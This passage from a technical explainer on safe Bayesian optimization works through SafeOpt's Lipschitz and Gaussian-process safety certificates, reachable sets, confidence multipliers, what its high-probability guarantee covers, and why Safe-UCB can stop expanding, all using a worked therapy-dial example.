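| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0 to 0.8 |

The trial at 0.4 shows that four new settings are safe, so the therapist may jump straight to 0.8 without trying those in between. At 0.8, the response is so close to the threshold that the range shown to be safe extends less than one step further on the dial, so the trial adds no new settings.

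### Why more trials do not help

Suppose the true value at 0.8 is 0.35, and a safe peak of 2.5 lies at 1.5. Repeating the trial at 0.8 can raise the lower bound there towards 0.35, but no higher, because a correct lower bound can't exceed the true value. Certifying 0.9 from 0.8 requires a lower bound of 0.4, so more trials at 0.8 can't certify it.

Nor can any other setting to the left do the job. For every $x' \le 0.8$, Lipschitz continuity gives $f(x') \le f(0.8) + 4(0.8 - x')$. Subtracting $4(0.9 - x')$ from both sides gives

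$$f(x') - 4(0.9 - x') \le f(0.8) - 0.4 = -0.05 < 0.$$

A setting further left may well have a higher value, but the certificate subtracts at least as much for the extra distance as the value can increase. Settings beyond 0.9 are even further away, so the therapist cannot skip past 0.9 either.

Every setting on the dial is in fact safe. If $f(1.5) = 2.5$ and $L = 4$, then $f(0.9)$ is at least $2.5 - 2.4 = 0.1$, and the settings between 0.9 and 1.5 have even higher guaranteed values. A therapist who had started at 1.5 could have certified 0.9 with a sufficiently precise measurement. But a therapist coming from the left cannot distinguish the true function from one that agrees with it up to 0.8, then keeps falling at a rate of 4 and reaches −0.05 at 0.9. Both functions respect the Lipschitz constant, so any method that relies only on this constant must rule out 0.9 even though it is safe, just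 as in Sridharan and Yoo's non-expandable sets.

The spacing of the dial also affects which settings can be certified. A neighbour at distance $s$ can be certified from a setting only if that setting's true value is at least $h + Ls$, which is 0.4 on this dial. If there were a setting at 0.85, the therapist could certify it from 0.8, and would then need a value of only 0.2 at 0.85 to certify 0.9. Finer steps can therefore let the expansion continue through settings whose values are only slightly above $h$, but they require more trials.

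The result also depends on the choice of $L$. With $L = 12$, the first trial would have a reach of 0.083, and the therapist would never leave the seed. With $L = 3$, the lower bound of 0.3 at 0.8 would be just enough to certify 0.9. But 3 is too small, since the function falls from at least 1.6 at 0.4 to 0.35 at 0.8, an average rate above 3.1. In their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues estimated $L$ from the slopes of random functions drawn from the same model as the test functions. That method works for a new patient only if the model is already right.

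An oversized constant is especially troublesome when decisions consist of on/off choices, because the smallest possible step is to flip one of them. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) uses the same certificate for such problems and estimates the constant from data. If the estimate is so high that it might block all expansion, the algorithm lowers it to the largest safety value among recently tried safe decisions, so that the neighbours of at least one of them pass the test. The algorithm does this to keep the search going, not because it has evidence that the function is smoother, so I would not call the decisions it admits this way certified.

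### The Gaussian process certificate

The alternative needs no parent. A decision $x'$ passes if its own lower confidence bound clears the threshold, $\ell_t(x') \ge h$, as the untried close neighbour's did in the earlier example with a single trial. Castell Blasco and Bouton certify antenna settings this way. The certificate depends on the kernel, on a bound on the RKHS norm, and on a multiplier $\beta$ large enough for the bounds to hold throughout the run. SafeOpt in its original form assumes more, because it takes $\ell(x)$ from the Gaussian process and then needs $L$ as well to get from $x$ to $x'$. (A later algorithm, LoSBO, drops the norm and keeps the Lipschitz constant, although Stenger and colleagues note that an upper bound on this constant is not trivial to find either.)

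Without $L$, the kernel's length scale supplies the assumption about steepness. Suppose the first trial at 0.2 returned 1.21, the noise variance is 0.01, the prior mean is zero, the prior variance is 1, and $\beta = 2$. The lower bound at 0.2 is then 1.0, as before. The table shows the guaranteed value at each setting under the Lipschitz certificate and under squared exponential kernels with three length scales.

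| Setting | Lipschitz, $L = 4$ | Length scale 0.2 | Length scale 0.5 | Length scale 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.87 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.50 | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | −1.82 | −0.51 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | −1.00 | −1.95 | −0.87 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | −1.40 | −1.99 | −1.17 | −0.11 |

With a length scale of 0.5, the two certificates give the same set of safe settings. Given the same reading, the therapist may move one step to the right with a length scale of 0.2, and five steps with a length scale of 1.0.

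The certificates differ more deeply when there are several readings. The Lipschitz certificate uses one parent at a time and always assumes the steepest possible fall, while a Gaussian process combines all the readings and can detect a trend. Suppose the therapist has exact readings of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.35 at settings 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The response is still falling, but more slowly. With the squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, these three readings alone give a prediction of 0.31 at 0.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The lower bound is 0.28, and even a multiplier of 10 would leave it at 0.13. The Gaussian process therefore certifies 0.9, which no Lipschitz argument could.

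Whether this inference is justified depends on how smooth the function is. If it is as smooth as the squared exponential kernel assumes, readings that fall more and more slowly are strong evidence of the next value. Under the exponential kernel, the roughest commonly used member of the Matérn family, only the nearest reading affects the prediction. With the same length scale and $\beta = 2$, the lower bound at 0.9 is −0.86. Noise would also quickly weaken the inference, which depends on small differences between readings.

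Sui and colleagues allow both certificates together, so that a decision passes if either condition holds:

$$\max\{\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x'),\; \ell_t(x')\} \ge h.$$

They add that in practice one can set $L = \infty$ and rely on the Gaussian process alone. Berkenkamp and colleagues do this on their quadrotor. They argue that a wrong Lipschitz constant makes the search either too conservative or unsafe, and that a kernel, which already encodes smoothness, is easier to specify. For their Matérn kernel, the expected steepness under the model is proportional to the prior standard deviation divided by the length scale, so halving the length scale doubles the steepness.

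SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound it has ever computed for each decision, so its safe set can grow but never shrink. The practical version by Berkenkamp and colleagues uses only the current bounds, so a low reading can remove a decision from the safe set unless it was in the seed set. Both rules are valid with the same high probability if the assumptions hold, but allowing removal seems wiser if there is any doubt about the model.

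### A bridge between the two assumptions

A bound on the RKHS norm already limits how fast a function can change, provided one measures distance in the right way. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out the relation:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \lVert f \rVert_k \, d_k(x,x'), \qquad d_k(x,x') = \sqrt{k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x')}.$$

The norm $\lVert f \rVert_k$ is a Lipschitz constant for $f$ under the kernel distance $d_k$, which is small when the kernel relates two decisions strongly. Whether the norm also gives a Lipschitz constant for ordinary distance depends on the kernel. With the squared exponential kernel and a prior variance of 1, it gives a constant of at most the norm divided by the length scale. It gives no finite constant with the exponential kernel, because $d_k$ then shrinks only like the square root of the ordinary distance.

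*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) builds this relation into the certificate by replacing $L\,d(x,x')$ with $\lVert f \rVert_k\,d_k(x,x')$. It does so because Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the Lipschitz constant only by giving up the proof that the algorithm explores everything it safely can. The replacement restores the proof, but it can be very cautious. On the dial, with a length scale of 0.5 and a norm bound of 5, the lower bound of 1.0 at the seed certifies only 0.1 and 0.3, both by a small margin.

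The therapist also still needs a bound on the norm. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, call a tight bound notoriously difficult to obtain and say that the Lipschitz constant, though easier to interpret, is usually unknown too. They instead generate many random functions consistent with the data and take the smallest value at each decision as its lower bound. These functions may contain jumps, which a Lipschitz constant rules out. The method still relies on an assumption, because its guarantee requires the true function to come from the same distribution as the random functions.

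### The reachable set

How far can repeated certification go from a given seed? Sui and colleagues answer with an operator that takes a set of safe decisions $S$ and adds everything one could certify after learning $f$ on $S$ to within an accuracy $\varepsilon$:

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x \in D : \text{some } x' \in S \text{ has } f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h\}.$$

The operator uses the true function, so it is a tool for analysis and not something the therapist can compute. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ is there because finitely many noisy trials never reveal $f(x')$ exactly. Applying the operator again to its own result adds what the new decisions can vouch for, and so on. The reachable set is the limit:

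$$\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0) = \lim_{n \to \infty} R_\varepsilon^n(S_0).$$

With finitely many decisions, the process ends after finitely many steps. On the dial, let $f(0.2) = 1.1$, $f(0.4) = 1.65$ and $f(0.6) = 0.9$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The first application expands the seed to the settings from 0 to 0.4, since $(1.1 - 0.1)/4 = 0.25$. The second extends the set to 0.7, and the third uses $f(0.6)$ to extend it to 0.8. Further applications add nothing, by the proof above. If the therapist could learn $f$ only to within 0.8, the reachable set would be the seed alone.

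Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested a function for which this accuracy matters. The value barely clears the threshold along a long stretch between the seed and the best safe decision, so an algorithm must learn the function there to within a very small error before it can cross the stretch.

### Why the global best is the wrong benchmark

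Sui and colleagues judge SafeOpt against the best decision in the reachable set,

$$f_\varepsilon^* = \max_{x \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(x),$$

and not against the best decision in $D$. Suppose the best setting from 0 to 0.8 is 0.4, with a value of 1.65. Judged against the peak of 2.5, a learner that found this setting and stayed there would lose 0.85 in every round for ever. So would the best conceivable learner with the same seed and only the same Lipschitz constant. The loss would measure the starting point and the assumptions, and say nothing about how well the algorithm chose its trials.

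The usual explanation for missing the global best is that it lies in a separate safe region, as *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) points out. Reaching that region takes an extra mechanism, such as a backup controller that can interrupt a trial. But in the dial example, the global best is out of reach even though no unsafe region lies in between.

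An algorithm that ignores safety can find decisions better than any in the reachable set. GP-UCB did this in Sui and colleagues' synthetic tests, so its regret, measured against the best reachable decision, was negative.

The benchmark becomes easier to meet as the assumptions become more cautious. With $L = 12$, the reachable set on the dial is $\{0.2\}$, so an algorithm that never leaves the seed finds the reachable optimum immediately. A proof of near-optimal performance is little use to a therapist who does not know whether the reachable set contains 900 settings or one.

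The benchmark is also defined using the Lipschitz certificate. Sui and colleagues state that no algorithm that can learn $f$ only to within $\varepsilon$ can establish that a decision outside $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is safe. This is correct if the algorithm can infer safety only from the Lipschitz constant, but the Gaussian process certified 0.9 as safe from three readings. When they add the Gaussian process certificate to SafeOpt, their bound on the number of trials grows with the size of $D$ instead of the size of the reachable set, presumably because the safe set can now spread beyond the reachable set.

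### Reachability without a Lipschitz constant

If the Gaussian process alone certifies decisions, the reachable set needs another definition. The obstacle is that a Gaussian process certificate depends on where the trials took place and on their noisy results, so the same true function can lead to different safe sets. Bottero and colleagues deal with this by considering all the models that the data could have produced:

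1. They take every possible data set and the Gaussian process that results from it.
2. They keep those whose confidence bounds contain the true safety function at every decision, after every trial. They call such a model well behaved.
3. Of these, they keep the models whose uncertainty $\beta\sigma$ is at most $\varepsilon$ on the current set $S$.
4. They define $R_\varepsilon(S)$ as the decisions that *all* the remaining models certify.

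Applying this operator repeatedly to the seed $x_0$ gives the largest reachable safe set, $S_\varepsilon(x_0)$, and the benchmark is the best decision in it. They prove that, on a finite set of decisions, their exploration rule certifies all of $S_\varepsilon(x_0)$ after a finite number of trials, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Berkenkamp and colleagues had found this kind of exploration proof difficult for a safe set without a Lipschitz constant.

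$S_\varepsilon(x_0)$ is "largest" only in the sense that it contains everything a learner can count on certifying regardless of the data it collects, since every well-behaved model must agree. A learner with favourable data may certify more, so the set is a lower bound. Sui and colleagues' reachable set is instead an upper bound on what the Lipschitz certificate can achieve.

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to calculate with. Let $\eta(x;S)$ be the standard deviation that would remain at $x$ if one knew the safety function exactly on all of $S$. A decision outside $S$ is reachable in one step if its true safety value $g(x)$ satisfies

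$$g(x) \ge \beta\,(\eta(x;S) + \varepsilon).$$

On the dial, with the squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, if the values at the nine settings from 0 to 0.8 were known exactly, the standard deviation at 0.9 would be about 0.0002. The true value at 0.9 is at least 0.1, so that setting is reachable for a small enough $\varepsilon$. The paper describes the resulting set as the largest that any safe learning algorithm can explore, but this can be true only for algorithms that use the same kernel and confidence bounds.

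### Several constraints at once

A decision that must satisfy several constraints has to pass a certificate for each. With safety functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$, thresholds $h_i$ and Lipschitz constants $L_i$, the safe set becomes

$$S_t = \bigcap_{i=1}^{q} \; \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{x' \in D : \ell_t^i(x) - L_i\,d(x,x') \ge h_i\},$$

where $\ell_t^i$ is the lower bound for $g_i$. The reachability operator changes in the same way, with an intersection over the constraints. For the Gaussian process certificate, a decision simply needs all its own lower bounds at or above their thresholds.

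The order of the two symbols matters. The union is inside the intersection, so different parents may vouch for different constraints. Suppose the original $f$ on the dial now serves as one constraint, and the therapist adds a second for the patient's comfort, with a threshold of 0 and a Lipschitz constant of 2. The lower bounds for comfort are 0.9 at 0.2 and 0.3 at 0.4. Consider the setting 0.6:

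| Parent | Original constraint at 0.6 | Comfort at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |

Certifying 0.6 as safe requires both parents, because 0.4 certifies only the original constraint there and 0.2 certifies only comfort. At 0.7, neither parent certifies comfort, so the safe set ends at 0.6, although the original constraint alone would have allowed 0.8.

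Giving each safety function its own Lipschitz constant can also enlarge the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues write their algorithm with a single $L$ for simplicity, while the 2018 paper by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues uses separate constants. A single constant has to be large enough for the steepest function, so here it would be 4 for comfort as well. The comfort reading at 0.2 would then have a reach of 0.225 instead of 0.45, and the safe set would end at 0.4.

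## What does the high-probability guarantee promise?

A certificate is only as good as the confidence bounds behind it, and with noisy measurements nobody can be certain that those bounds are correct. Sui and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee that may fail with probability at most $\delta$, a number the user chooses. Their Theorem 1 requires safe seeds, a valid Lipschitz constant, a known upper bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of $f$, and noise that averages to zero and never exceeds a known size. With a large enough multiplier $\beta_t$, two statements then hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

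$$f(x_t) \ge h \ \text{ for every } t \ge 1, \qquad f(\hat{x}_t) \ge f_\varepsilon^* - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } t \ge t^*.$$

The first means that every trial is safe, however long the run lasts. In the second, $\hat{x}_t$ is the certified decision with the highest lower bound, which the therapist would adopt if the run stopped at round $t$. After $t^*$ trials it is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best decision in the reachable set. The number $t^*$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

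$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C_1\,(|\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\ln(1 + 1/\lambda)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process, $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ is the number of decisions reachable with perfect measurements, and $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ trials could reveal about $f$. (Sui and colleagues write $\beta$ for the square of the multiplier, so their condition contains $\beta$ where this one has $\beta^2$.)

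### Why every trial is safe

The safety proof uses probability only once, to establish that

$$\Pr\big[\,\ell_t(x) \le f(x) \le u_t(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in D \text{ and every } t \ge 1\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Suppose the bounds hold in this sense. The seed set contains only safe decisions by assumption. Each decision that SafeOpt adds in round $t$ gets its Lipschitz certificate from a parent in $S_{t-1}$, and the certificate is valid because the parent's lower bound is correct. By induction, every $S_t$ contains only safe decisions. SafeOpt only tries decisions in $S_t$, so every decision it tries is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues extend the proof to several constraints by repeating it for each safety function.

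The proof needs bounds that hold for every decision at once, because the data determine which decision becomes a parent. If 1,000 lower bounds each had a 99 per cent chance of being correct individually, ten would be too high on average, and an algorithm that looks for high lower bounds would tend to pick those. The bounds must also hold in every round, because SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound it has computed, so a bound that is too high in round 3 can still certify decisions in round 300.

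### Why the safe set keeps growing until it is complete

Suppose the safe set stays the same for $n$ trials. During that time SafeOpt always tries the most uncertain decision among the expanders, whose trials might enlarge the safe set, and the potential maximizers, which might be the best decisions in it. Since $\gamma_t$ limits how much there is to learn, the widest confidence interval among these decisions is at most

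$$\sqrt{\frac{C_1\,\beta_t^2\,\gamma_t}{n}},$$

and it eventually shrinks to $\varepsilon$.

If some decision in the reachable set $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is still missing at that point, there must be an uncertified $x'$ and a certified $x$ with

$$f(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The upper bound at $x$ is at least $f(x)$, so $x$ is an expander and its interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide. Its lower bound is then at least $f(x) - \varepsilon$, which is enough to certify $x'$. That contradicts the assumption that $x'$ is uncertified, so the safe set must either grow or already contain everything in $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

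As long as the bounds hold, the safe set stays within $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$. Each expansion adds at least one decision, so the set can expand at most $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ times. The extra 1 in the formula for $t^*$ allows for a final period in which SafeOpt narrows down the best decision.

### What δ covers

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that the probability is over the data, while $f$ is fixed. If one patient, whose responses never change, repeated the whole course of trials many times with fresh measurement noise each time, then with $\delta = 0.01$ at most one course in a hundred would contain an unsafe trial, on average. This limit applies to every function that satisfies the assumptions.

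The guarantee does not limit how many unsafe trials a failed course contains or how much harm they do. A single false lower bound can certify a neighbourhood of unsafe decisions, so unsafe trials may well come in clusters. The probability $\delta$ also applies to each course separately, not to a whole clinic. If 1,000 patients each go through a course with $\delta = 0.01$, an average of up to ten of them may have an unsafe trial.

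A limit on the risk of each trial is much weaker than the same limit on the risk of the whole run. If each of 100 trials had an independent 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent by adding up the risks, the therapist would have to limit each trial's risk to 0.01 per cent. When nobody knows in advance how long the run will last, the usual method is to allow round $t$ a risk of $6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$, because these allowances add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many rounds.

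A Bayesian credible interval differs in another way. It treats $f$ itself as random, so a 99 per cent interval contains the true value with that probability if nature drew the patient's response function from the Gaussian process. It also usually concerns one decision at one moment. Srinivas and colleagues remove this second restriction by dividing the permitted risk among all decisions and rounds, which gives

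$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{|D|\,t^2 \pi^2}{6\delta}}.$$

With 100 decisions, $t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier is 5.35, compared with 2.58 for a single 99 per cent interval. The formula has the advantage of needing no bound on the norm, but its guarantee is an average over all the patients possible under the model. The failures could all fall on the most unusual 1 per cent of patients, who would then each almost certainly have an unsafe trial. The guarantee for a fixed $f$ rules this out if the norm bound is also correct for those patients.

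### How large the multiplier must be

The multiplier for a fixed $f$ usually depends on the information gain, which measures how much a set of trials reduces uncertainty about $f$. Srinivas and colleagues define it as

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \det\!\left(\mathbf{I} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values among the tried decisions. With a prior variance of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, a single trial has an information gain of 1.20. Repeating it ten times gives only 2.31, because later readings mostly confirm the first. Ten trials at completely unrelated decisions give 12.0. The quantity $\gamma_t$ is the largest gain that any $t$ trials could achieve, so it is smaller for kernels that relate many decisions strongly.

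For SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues took over a multiplier that Srinivas and colleagues had derived:

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}.$$

With $B = 2$, $\gamma_t = 10$, $t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier is about 994. If the prediction at the seed is 1 above the threshold and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the therapist would have to repeat the seed nearly 10,000 times before its lower bound rose above the threshold. The multiplier would keep growing in the meantime.

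Chowdhury and Gopalan published a much smaller one in 2017, which according to Fiedler and colleagues became the most common choice in the analysis of such algorithms:

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}.$$

This formula allows sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose extreme values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. With the same information gain of 10 and $R = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 2.56. Raising the norm bound $B$ from 2 to 10 increases it to about 10.56, because this formula adds $B$ directly. The same change has almost no effect in the older formula, because the noise term there is so large. A realistic norm bound therefore matters much more in the newer formula, but *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that one is rarely available in practice.

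Both formulas use $\gamma$, the information gain of the best trials anyone could have chosen. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a version from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori that uses the trials that actually took place:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}} \sqrt{\ln \det\!\left(\mathbf{I} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}_t\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

A computer can evaluate this directly from the kernel matrix.

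Comparing the multipliers alone can be misleading, because the formulas treat noise differently. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula requires $\lambda$ to be at least 1, even if the real noise is tiny. With $\lambda = 1$ and a prior variance of 1, the information gain from ten trials cannot exceed 3.5, so the value of 10 in the example could not occur. A large $\lambda$ also makes the Gaussian process give each reading less weight, which increases its standard deviation.

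We can illustrate the effect with the earlier reading of 1.21 at dial setting 0.2, using a length scale of 0.5. We assume that the response has a norm of at most 2, the noise never exceeds 0.1, and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Formula | $\lambda$ | Multiplier after one trial | Standard deviation at 0.2 | Lower bound at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SafeOpt | 0.01 | over 320 | 0.10 | below −30 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1 | 2.35 | 0.71 | −1.05 |
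| Determinant | 0.01 | 5.72 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The formula with the smallest multiplier does not give the best bound. Even the determinant formula is conservative here, since subtracting the largest possible noise from the reading shows that the true value is at least 1.11. The determinant formula's lower bound at the next setting, 0.3, is −0.09, so the Gaussian process certifies nothing beyond the seed. With a multiplier of 2, it certified every setting up to 0.4 from the same reading. This helps explain why, as far as Fiedler and colleagues know, earlier implementations all used heuristic multipliers, although doing so invalidates the guarantee.

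### How many trials the theorem asks for

The number $t^*$ is extremely pessimistic. With 100 reachable decisions, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the constant $C_1$ is 1.73, and the condition becomes

$$t^* \ge \frac{1.73 \times 101}{0.1^2}\,\beta^2\gamma \approx 17{,}500\,\beta^2\gamma.$$

Even a multiplier of 2 and an information gain of 10 give 700,000 trials, and the original multiplier of 994 gives more than 170 billion.

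A crude method needs far fewer than $t^*$ trials. The therapist could try each certified decision 61 times, average the readings, use the Lipschitz constant to certify further decisions, and repeat. If the noise is normal, all 100 averages lie within 0.05 of the true values with probability at least 99 per cent. That is accurate enough to certify the whole of $\bar{R}_{0.1}(S_0)$ and find its best decision to within 0.1, after at most 6,100 trials. The excess in $t^*$ therefore comes from the analysis, which allows for every expansion adding only one decision and requiring full accuracy first. On the dial, by contrast, one trial at 0.4 added four settings.

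In their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt for 100 trials on a grid of 2,500 decisions. Only the first half of the theorem applies to such a run.

The bound does establish that the search ends. On a finite set of decisions, $\gamma_t$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $t$, so a finite $t^*$ always exists. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises the bound at least fourfold, which gives a rough idea of how the effort grows. Sui and colleagues offer a more useful test for deciding when to stop. Once every expander and potential maximizer has a confidence interval no wider than $\varepsilon$, the recommended decision is within $\varepsilon$ of the reachable optimum, with the same high probability. The therapist can check the interval widths from the data, without knowing how many decisions are reachable.

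### Tighter bounds and the choice of trials

The determinant formula multiplies everything by the Gaussian process's standard deviation, which combines two kinds of uncertainty. Far from the data, the standard deviation is large because nobody has tried anything nearby, and there is little reason to widen the bound further for noise. Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, separate the two:

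$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le B\sqrt{\sigma_t^2(x) - s_t^2(x)} + \sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}\; s_t(x).$$

Here $s_t(x)$ is the standard deviation of the prediction due to measurement noise alone. The first term accounts for the lack of data. The second accounts for the noise, and its multiplier stays at 3.26 for $\delta = 0.01$ regardless of the number of trials. For the single reading on the dial, the lower bounds at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.86, 0.46 and 0.04, so the reading is enough to certify every setting from 0 to 0.4.

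Molodchyk and colleagues also compared the bounds in 100 simulated runs of 100 trials each. Average regret was 117 per cent higher with the determinant formula and 210 per cent higher with another older bound. But they obtained the norm bound by fitting the true function, which is not possible with a real patient.

More seriously, their inequality holds for one decision at a time. They apply it to whichever decision the algorithm selects, but the algorithm uses the same noisy data to make that selection and tends to pick decisions that the noise makes look good. The result therefore does not replace SafeOpt's guarantee for the whole run, and comparing it with bounds that hold for all decisions at once is not quite fair.

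Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, extend the approach to all decisions and all rounds. They place a grid over the decisions, divide the permitted risk among grid points and rounds, and add a small term to account for the gaps between points. With 100 grid points, $t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the noise multiplier rises to 5.60, a modest increase. In their tests with up to 1,000 data points, their bounds were always tighter than those from the determinant formula.

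However, they treat the tried decisions as fixed in advance, and their tests drew those decisions at random. SafeOpt chooses each trial after seeing the earlier results, which can bias even a simple average. Suppose the therapist takes one reading and adds a second only if the first falls below a threshold that happens to equal the true value. The average then overstates the true value by about 0.2 noise standard deviations, although each reading on its own is unbiased.

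Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, show how much this can matter. They construct a kernel and a rule for choosing trials for which, with probability at least 6/11, the error at one particular decision is at least of order

$$\left(B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\gamma_t}\right)\sigma_t(x).$$

For that kernel, the determinant formula is within a constant factor of the best possible. So a multiplier that grows only logarithmically, like that of Teutsch and colleagues, cannot be valid for every kernel when earlier results influence later trials. It is not yet known whether such a multiplier is valid for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, which most applications use. Until this is known, the determinant formula is the safer choice for SafeOpt.

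If the noise has a hard limit, a bound can avoid probability. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives a tight bound of this kind that unifies several earlier ones. Such a bound holds for every noise sequence within the limit, so it stays valid however the therapist chooses the trials. But it must allow for the worst possible noise in every reading, which is why Teutsch and colleagues find deterministic bounds overly conservative.

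### Noise with extreme values

Sub-Gaussian bounds can fail when a sensor occasionally returns wild readings. Teutsch and colleagues also cover noise for which the user knows only the variance, but in the example with 100 grid points, this raises the noise multiplier from 5.60 to about 1,800. It rises because the bound now has to use Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes almost nothing about the noise. Alternatively, they discard very large readings, which keeps the multiplier small but requires an upper limit on the typical size of the readings themselves.

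In their scenario-programming paper, Tokmak and colleagues instead assume that a computer can generate noise from the right distribution. In each round, their algorithm draws many simulated noise values and uses the largest as a limit on the real noise. The confidence multiplier is the norm plus a term that grows with the sum of the squared limits so far. The method works the same way for noise with extreme values and for noise whose size depends on the decision.

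Their guarantee has two probability levels, $\nu$ and $\kappa$. $\nu$ is the permitted chance that the real noise exceeds its limit, and $\kappa$ is the permitted chance that the simulated values were too unrepresentative to keep the first chance within $\nu$. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, as in their experiments, a problem with one unknown function needs 71 simulated values in the first round and 158 in the hundredth.

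The 10 per cent is not comparable with $\delta = 0.1$. Tokmak and colleagues state their safety theorem for the whole run, but the result it relies on limits the chance of an excess in each round separately. With only that limit, the probability of no excess over 50 rounds could be as low as 0.5 per cent. A single excess need not invalidate the confidence bounds, because they depend on the total noise, but the argument does not show that the whole run is safe with at least 90 per cent probability.

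In one synthetic test, extreme noise values led a standard algorithm to run unsafe trials, while the new algorithm stayed safe. The comparison favoured the new algorithm because the standard one used a noise scale of 0.00001, far below the real noise. More convincingly, the new algorithm tuned a simulated robot arm over 200 trials without a violation. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the multiplier grows slowly enough for $t^*$ to be finite.

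## Which safe decision should be tried next?

The therapist needs a criterion besides safety to choose which certified setting to try next. A trial near the edge of the safe set may certify new settings, while a trial at a promising setting helps find the best one certified so far. The therapist needs both kinds of trial, because the best certified setting may be mediocre and a much better one may lie just beyond the edge.

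### Why optimism alone gets stuck

The obvious approach is to keep GP-UCB's rule and apply it only to the safe set. Sui and colleagues call this heuristic Safe-UCB:

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in S_t} \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

Safe-UCB certifies decisions in the same way as SafeOpt, so it is just as safe. The trouble is that it may stop expanding.

A small change to the earlier dial example shows why. The true value at 0.8 is now 0.5 instead of 0.35, and the response rises steadily from there to the peak of 2.5 at 1.5. The therapist can now reach the peak, because a lower bound of 0.4 at setting 0.8 is enough to certify 0.9. Suppose that after a few trials the safe set runs from 0 to 0.8 and the model gives the following bounds, with $L = 4$ and a threshold of 0 as before.

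| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Value needed to certify 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Safe-UCB picks 0.4, which has the highest upper bound. The true value there is 1.65, so a correct upper bound can never fall below that, and no other upper bound in the safe set exceeds 1.5. Unless later readings push another upper bound above 1.65, Safe-UCB will keep repeating 0.4 and never find the peak. The setting 0.8 is poor in itself and worth trying only because it leads to better ones, which Safe-UCB's formula doesn't take into account.

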